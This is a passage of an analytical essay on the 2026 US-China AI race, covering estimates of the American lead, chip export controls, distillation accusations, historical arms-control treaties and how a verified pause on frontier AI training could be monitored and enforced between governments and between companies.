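Estimates of the US lead over China in 2026 ranged from two months (The Cipher Brief) to two years (Trump, quoted by CBS News). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British estimate in the table, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports the joint one, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the American one.

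| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief, April 2026 | American and Chinese frontier models, no method given | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, a research institute | The best closed models and the best open-weight ones | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Closed frontier models and Chinese open-weight ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| British and American governments, July 2026 | American models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, on cyber tasks | About 6 months |
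| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | No method given | 1 to 2 years |

The tests measure how old an American model is when a Chinese one matches it. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This method leaves out unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. Epoch's figure compares open with closed models, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. The lead also varies by task. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was well behind in abstract reasoning, software and cybersecurity.

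Researchers don't agree on the trend either. The British institute found that the gap, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, found that it was widening, and an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

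Chinese media prefer to report the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. Such figures can make a lead look smaller than it is. If one model answers 96% of a test correctly and another answers 93%, they are three points apart, but the second makes almost twice as many mistakes.

A small error in estimating a lead in months can also mean a large error in estimating the difference in capability. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. On that estimate, a six-month lead makes the leader's models 2.8 times as capable, and a twelve-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

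The United States leads China by more in computing power than in the quality of its models. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times as much total computing power as China, and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. If that is right, Chinese developers are doing better than their own chips would allow, perhaps because they rent or smuggle American chips and learn from American models.

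### Why neither side will freeze the lead

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, McGuire estimates the American lead at six months to a year. He argues that a lead of this size prevents an agreement, because Washington won't accept limits that let China catch up, and Beijing won't accept limits that keep it in second place while it thinks it can still win. He finds that the main Cold War treaties either preserved parity between the two sides or came after one side decided it had lost. His main example of the second kind is the INF Treaty of 1987. Moscow gave up 1,846 missiles and Washington 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race.

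Uncertainty about the size of the lead makes this worse. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and racing costs each side 1. If Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 8 from the race. If Beijing thinks its own chance is 40%, it expects 3. Together they would need at least 11 to give up racing, but there is only 10 to share. If both put Washington's chance at 75%, they would expect 6.5 and 1.5, so they could divide the 10 in a way that left both better off than racing. But neither has much reason to settle the question by showing the other its best models. Trump said after the September summit that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

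McGuire wants to lower Beijing's estimate of its chances by tightening chip controls until the US lead reaches 18 or 24 months. If Beijing then saw only a 10% chance of winning, it would expect to gain nothing from racing and might accept a deal that left the United States far ahead in return for modest limits on American AI. This plan depends on Washington being willing to accept some limits once it felt safe. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a larger lead was always better. If officials think this way, a longer lead would make Washington less willing to negotiate even as it made Beijing more willing.

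The Institute for Law & AI published an argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it would preserve the balance of power. McGuire also finds that equals can agree, so the two views are closer than they look. On both views, the present situation is awkward because the American lead is too large to ignore but doesn't settle the contest.

Distrust of Beijing's motives can stop a deal however large the lead is. McGuire says that China is extremely sceptical of arms control and sees it as a tool that great powers use to protect their advantages. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says that China strongly favours arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat. These accounts of what Beijing wants can't both be right, but an American official who believes either will be reluctant to sign.

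### Chip controls as an obstacle

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, described the targets as chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes those rules as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI, so by then a gap between the two countries in AI had itself become a goal of American policy.

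Trump partly reversed course in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington collected a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia still could not sell newer chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials hoped H200 sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips without giving up America's lead.

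Beijing hesitated for much the same reason. By May 2026 Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but several pulled back on guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted to encourage domestic chipmakers, and they reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States had hidden vulnerabilities. Some sales went ahead, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. Another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia and its buyers both wanted the trade, but each government was thinking about which country would later depend on the other. This is close to the kind of failure Grieco described.

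On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The rule that took effect on 19 November aims to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced chips they cannot buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses for training. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,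 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list.

The rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The bureau also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Beijing threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect.

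### The accusations of copying

The leading American laboratories also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, and the Chinese developers deny it. In distillation, a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This can replace part of an expensive training process. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly in this way, using banned American chips in Thailand.

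McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's model. This is weak evidence on its own, because any developer that trains on web pages will collect some of Claude's answers. McGuire also mentions similarities between the two models' language, which are harder to explain as an accident.

If the accusations are true, they make a deal less likely in two ways. American officials who expect their country's work to be copied will doubt that it can keep a lead while slowing down, and those who call the copying theft will find it hard to defend concessions to the side they accuse. Chinese commentators have their own suspicions. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying in the Chinese state press that American companies "all want others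 to slow down while they keep running". Amodei's September essay, which also asked for a crackdown on copying, gave Beijing some reason to think so.

### What governments can trade

Governments can even out unequal gains by adding something else to the bargain. In the earlier example, the United States gained 2 and China gained 5. If China also made a trade concession that lowered its own gain by 1.5 and raised the American gain by 1.5, each would gain 3.5. With no gap between them, k would no longer matter.

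Competing developers have much less room than governments to compensate each other for concessions. If OpenAI paid Google to delay a model, the payment would be strong evidence of an illegal agreement. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can break competition law by paying a rival to postpone a cheaper version of its medicine.

The United States and China have already bargained over export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both countries then shelved the new measures as part of a truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

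The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that governments can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both see it as deciding their relative power. This is too strong, since Washington did put a price on access to some AI chips with the H200 licences. But chips are poor compensation to offer if the US wants to keep its lead. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that sales of a newer chip would have cut the American advantage in computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. Tariff cuts or farm purchases do not change the lead in this way, so they suit a deal between rivals better.

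Beijing may still want the chips more than anything else. KJZZ reported that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. That week he also told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the US promised to sell China each generation of chips after a fixed delay, as long as China kept an agreement on AI, Beijing would have something to lose without getting the newest hardware. McGuire would rule this out, because he wants the AI dialogue to exclude export controls. He has good reason to fear that Beijing would talk about nothing else, as it did in Geneva, but excluding export controls would also remove the concession Beijing has asked for most often.

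Linking issues is also risky because a dispute over one part of a bargain can bring down the rest. The two governments still had not finished their deal on mutual tariff cuts by the Shenzhen summit. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, asked CNA how they could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver that one. She added that Beijing did not know whom to talk to in Washington, where Bessent wanted tighter chip controls than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did. A bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment could also undo whatever Trump promised, and the Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

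### Five battleships to three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can accept unequal limits on weapons they consider vital. The United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none could easily afford, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. All five agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

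Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. They believed an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70%, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so the American negotiators refused to go higher.

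In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from Hawaii. Consistent with Powell's argument, Japan could agree to this because the United States could not easily use its larger fleet against it.

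The treaty partly contradicts McGuire's history. Britain had the world's largest navy and had not lost a naval race, yet it accepted equality with the United States. Japan fits his account better. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, signed because he had concluded that Japan could not outbuild the Americans. But the rule on fortifications kept Japan strong in its own waters, so he did not have to regard it as beaten in every respect.

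Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies soon began to compete in building cruisers. When a second treaty in 1930 held Japan to 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, nationalists accused the government of betraying the navy, and one of them shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, which made a war with the United States more likely and the American advantage more threatening. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy for the first time to build up to its treaty limits. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

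The unequal limits of the 1922 naval treaty lasted almost fifteen years, far longer than anyone can forecast AI. A similar treaty today might set a ratio for computing power and compensate China with trade or delayed access to chips. Washington would probably refuse a ratio of five to three, which would greatly improve China's present position, while Xi would find ten to one hard to defend at home. The 1922 negotiators also had an easier task because battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch.

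## How a breach would be detected, and whether in time

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so a breach is harder to see than extra warships, which a naval attaché could count in a dockyard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a rival is using its declared chips as it says it is, and that it has no other chips.

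Hidden chips are a smaller problem among companies in one country than between governments. An American developer would struggle to keep a large data centre secret from regulators or investors, because it needs planning permits, a grid connection, invoices from chip suppliers and accounts that auditors can read. A government can grant the permits itself and classify the paperwork.

### What inspectors can see now

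Companies can admit auditors and evaluators by contract, and a legislature can compel them to. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic to assess its risks. Nobody has asked them to certify to Google that Anthropic has stopped training, but with the access they have, that would be a modest extra step. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which gives the state a source of information inside each company.

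More methods for detecting a breach have been proposed than governments now use. The table mostly follows Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for a working paper that RAND published in July 2025 without formal peer review.

| Method | What it can show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Secret projects that employees know about | Usable with little preparation |
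| Chip counts and data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are present | Possible with existing technology, but no US-China agreement provides for them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared chips, or work that doesn't match the owner's account | Meters exist, but reading AI work from them needs research |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the chips run only the declared work | Needs design, manufacture and testing |
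| Security features built into chips | Which program ran, with which model and data | Some features are common, but a state could probably get around them |

Larger data centres are much easier to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a site with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

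Once inspectors are in a data centre, they can check the chips' serial numbers against a register and compare the building's electricity use with what those chips should need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this power accounting. If the owner has declared 10,000 chips and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the building should draw about 14 megawatts. If it draws 20, inspectors should look for about 4,300 more chips. But they can't determine from the meter what any of the chips are computing.

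Inspectors could ask the owner of the chips to log its work, then rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. If the log is false, the results should not match it. Inspectors could also limit the chips to slow connections. The chips could still run finished models for customers but would be nearly useless for training, which with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to counter every evasion they considered, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

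Chips that report on their own use would require the fewest inspection visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a determined state are two to five years away. Until then, each government would depend heavily on insiders to reveal a breach. This method has a long record, but its results are unpredictable because it works only if someone who knows about the breach is willing to disclose it.

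### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a verifiable limit on development might require. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
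| More than 10²³ operations to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² operations and these limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Free |

The upper limit is below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not build larger ones.

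Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it in a declared facility. It would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, then monitor how the owner used them, both in person and with cameras and meters. If they could not confirm that the use was permitted, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

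The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training, since 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But a country that secretly linked 100 such clusters could finish the forbidden 10²⁴ run in a week. Training across distant sites is difficult because the connections are slow, and the draft bans research that would make it easier. Barnett suggests internet providers could also look for the data transfers such training would produce, although a competent state might disguise them.

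Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if no one hid any chips. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen permitted chips could then train it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at roughly 5,000, few enough to follow. They concede that a small group pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers could escape notice.

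Under the draft, any country could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of approval. But an executive council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would have to approve each request by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A veto would still arouse suspicion, and Baker and colleagues note that governments could agree to treat a refusal as a breach. The draft leaves the accuser to decide whether a refusal is a breach, and the accuser would have to act without having seen the site.

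Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign this agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. The agreement is useful because it shows how much a real limit involves. None of the understandings Trump and Xi have announced provides for a register, an inspector or a count of chips.

### What an inspector learns besides compliance

Governments might refuse such a treaty even if the technology worked. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. For example, if Washington needed 60 site visits a year to trust Beijing, and Beijing thought more than 40 would endanger it, they couldn't agree. This would be true even if both preferred a verified limit to an arms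 race.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) avoided this problem. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 missiles and bombers each, carrying 6,000 warheads as counted under the treaty's rules. Satellites had already found the missile silos, so inspections revealed little about their locations. The host covered a missile's warheads to hide their design, but inspectors could still count them. Inspecting a submarine in port made it no easier to find at sea. The two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and they also shared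 almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

Inspections can end when relations worsen. New START, which replaced the earlier treaty in 2011, also allowed inspections. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's exchange of information, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. An AI agreement would run the same risk, since Beijing has cut off military contacts before.

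The Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow and Washington signed in 1972, had no inspectors. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly built up the largest germ weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that employed tens of thousands of people. A plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so satellite pictures proved little. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the Reagan administration made the outbreak a major part of its case that the Soviets were breaking the convention. The administration could not prove the charge. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a Leningrad institute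 defected to Britain.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would endanger its defences against germ weapons and its drug companies' trade secrets. It judged these risks too great even though the Soviet Union had deceived it.

A rival probably knows where a large data centre is, just as it would with a missile silo. But it is harder to know what the data centre is doing, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, as the equipment in a vaccine plant can. An inspector who examined the code closely enough to tell the difference might also learn how to copy the model or, in a military data centre, what the model was for. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that confirm a fact about a program without showing the program itself, much as the covers allowed inspectors to count warheads.

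Gathering chips in known places creates another danger, because it makes them easier to attack. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in known locations, since other countries could disable the chips quickly if their owner broke the agreement. But the Chinese military would see the sites as potential targets, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this could be enough to make Beijing refuse.

In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals that had expected deception to risk intensive inspections. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since Moscow accepted foreign inspectors at a missile factory two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. China has not yet had a comparable political change.

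### How long a leader can afford to wait

Even perfect inspectors are useless if they report a breach too late. The response window is the time between the start of a breach and when it becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long that window might be and how it would change during a pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its numbers illustrate a scenario rather than estimate the position of the United States or China.

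The model has a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Own research adds a certain amount each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as it catches up. If the leader stops, a follower with own research *a*, diffusion rate δ and initial gap G draws level after

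ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months.

Suppose the follower is 100 units behind the leader, its own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at almost 17 units a month, and at that speed it would cover 100 units in six months, so it is six months behind. But if the leader halts, diffusion adds less each month as the gap shrinks. The follower then takes 12 months to catch up, covering 69 units in the first six months and the last 31 in the next six.

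This gives a leader some room to slow down alone. In Gan's fuller version, research speeds up as models improve, computing power doubles every six months, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. It can slow down for longer if it always moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which requires only about 0.9% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But a leader that moves this slowly will have almost no lead left when it finishes.

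A leader that slows down alone can also make the world more dangerous, depending on when it does so. The table shows Gan's results for the case where the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power for making AI more capable and 25% for safety | 41% |
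| Slows down whenever the monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% |
| Keeps its newest models out of its own research for a fixed time | 87% |

The policies in the last two rows would lower the risk if the leader had no rival, but in a race they slow the leader late, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two dangerous programmes run at once. The policy in the last row resembles the wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. The result gives Amodei a reason to want China included, but it doesn't test his proposal, because Gan's delay may differ in length and his scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe in the leader's programme alone.

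If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27%, barely below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The gain from an agreement comes from longer pauses, which the leader can't risk by itself. Gan gets 7% for a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3% for one of 36. These figures apply only if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its programme safely. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

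### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to a joint pause and keep to it. In his example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

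| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries advance. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own programme, and both then get 1.0. If inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average, they catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when that probability reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2, the payoff for cheating undetected, average out to 2.5, the payoff for complying.

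At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and deterrence needs about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. At 0.032 findings the cost is 0.86, which leaves each country a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race. Since cooperation without monitoring costs is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5. That limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate the window must be at least 6.89 months to deter a breach. If the window is shorter, at least one country does better to refuse the agreement.

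Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To raise the chance of catching it to 90% at the start of the pause, each side would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Gan's result therefore holds for officials who trust that the other side calculates as it does in the model, but it would not reassure a senator who wants to know whether inspectors would catch China cheating.

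The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But if a race carried the 80% risk in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather wait than race. A follower that knew this would not fear being discovered, so monitoring could not deter it until safety research had made racing less dangerous. On those figures, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A greater shared danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives both countries more reason to want one.

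### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop training more capable models but keep installing chips. The visible gap between their best models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating in the second year has much more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it can close the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
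|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile between month 18 and month 24. Gan puts the date at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months, but the date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
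|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

If the cost is halved, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable, so each country will give up more to protect it and gains less by breaking it.

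Gan's calculations suggest that negotiators should limit chips as well as training. If neither country added computing power during the pause, the window would not shrink. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Such a cap would cost Nvidia and its suppliers a great deal, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can work out what the chips are computing.

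More evenly matched rivals have less time to detect a breach. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement can start at Gan's standard monitoring cost, though one can at half that cost. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. The agreement then never starts if a six-month lead is decisive, but lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months.

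This complicates the claim by McGuire and others that equals can agree more easily. Equality may help governments settle the terms, since neither has to accept permanent second place, but it leaves each with less time to respond if the other cheats. Estimates of the American lead differ so much that officials could not say which of Gan's cases applied.

### What the calculation leaves out

Gan assumes that being overtaken for a time is a disaster for the leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. Since the cheating doesn't change who finishes first, the response window matters only if a country could use a temporary lead, for example to cripple its rival's data centres with a cyberattack.

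In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe whatever they report. Real findings are often ambiguous. For more than ten years, experts disagreed about whether tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A government that restarted on weak evidence could end an agreement the other side was keeping.

Even with good inspectors and an agreement that would work, both countries may race because each expects the other to, as in the repeated game. Gan shows that cooperation can hold under certain conditions, but his model gives no reason to expect that two governments would arrive at it.

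Gan's most important omission is the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. He counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the danger of letting a rival look inside. In his example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and with a 12-month window the agreement can start only if that cost is no more than 47. If officials judged the harm from exposure to foreign inspectors to be three-quarters as large as the cost of the inspections, the total would pass that limit and they would not sign. Devices that protect secrets could therefore help as much as devices that detect cheating.

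Past breaches took far longer to prove than any of the windows in Gan's example. The Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, and the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about six years after the first tests of the missile in question. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, which should make it easier to find than a laboratory. Still, a government that relied on defectors and satellites alone could easily fail to detect a breach within a seven-month window. It would need inspectors in the data centres from the start of a pause, with the terms of their access agreed beforehand.

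### How much of this applies to rival companies

Gan's model is about two countries, but its account of catching up fits companies well. Engineers change jobs, researchers talk, and developers can study one another's products, so knowledge spreads quickly between them. The leading American companies also have large computing resources, so they are closer to Gan's evenly matched rivals than to his main example. By his formula, if the leader halted, a company three months behind with the same computing power would catch up in 2.6 months through its own research alone, and sooner with the spread of knowledge between them.

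Companies can make up for a short window with faster detection. An evaluator with an employee's access should notice a large secret training run within weeks. If detection took a month on average, the chance of catching a breach within 2.6 months would be 92%, far above the 32% that deters governments in Gan's example. The evaluator would also cost far less than international inspections.

Openness to inspection is also less dangerous for a company than for a government. A company may lose trade secrets, but a leak does not expose its headquarters to attack, and it can sue an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement. Governments have no comparable protection against each other's inspectors.

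The shrinking window hardly matters for the pauses companies have tried so far. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 17% during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. It would grow sixteenfold over a two-year pause, and companies would then face the same problem as governments.

The threat to restart also applies to companies, and it is probably more believable from them because they lose customers every month they wait. But Gan considers only two parties. With five companies, each would have to monitor four others, and if one restarted after catching another cheating, the remaining three would have a reason to restart too. A single auditor that reported to all five would make monitoring easier, though it could not prevent the chain of restarts.

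These advantages don't extend across the border, because OpenAI can't put an evaluator inside DeepSeek unless Beijing allows it. Getting that permission may require an agreement between governments, as it did for financial audits. For more than a decade, China cited state secrets to prevent American inspectors from fully examining the audit records of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would expel such companies from American exchanges. Beijing reached an agreement with the American regulator in August 2022, and the regulator's inspectors examined the files in Hong Kong that autumn. The companies had wanted to keep their listings all along, but only the two governments could agree to the inspections.

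## Which agreement has to come first

Companies needed their governments to settle the audit dispute, but governments also depend on companies. A president who wants to slow frontier AI has to learn from the developers what they are training. Slowing down will also be easier if the developers' lead over China is long.

So far this dependence has given everyone a reason to wait. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could narrow the American lead to a few months, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* leaves decisions about the pace of AI to democratic governments rather than any one laboratory. Trump resisted guardrails in September to protect the lead these companies had built. Anthropic's six-week delay was an exception, and no competitor followed it. Proposals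 for ending the deadlock differ mainly in who should act first.

### Companies first

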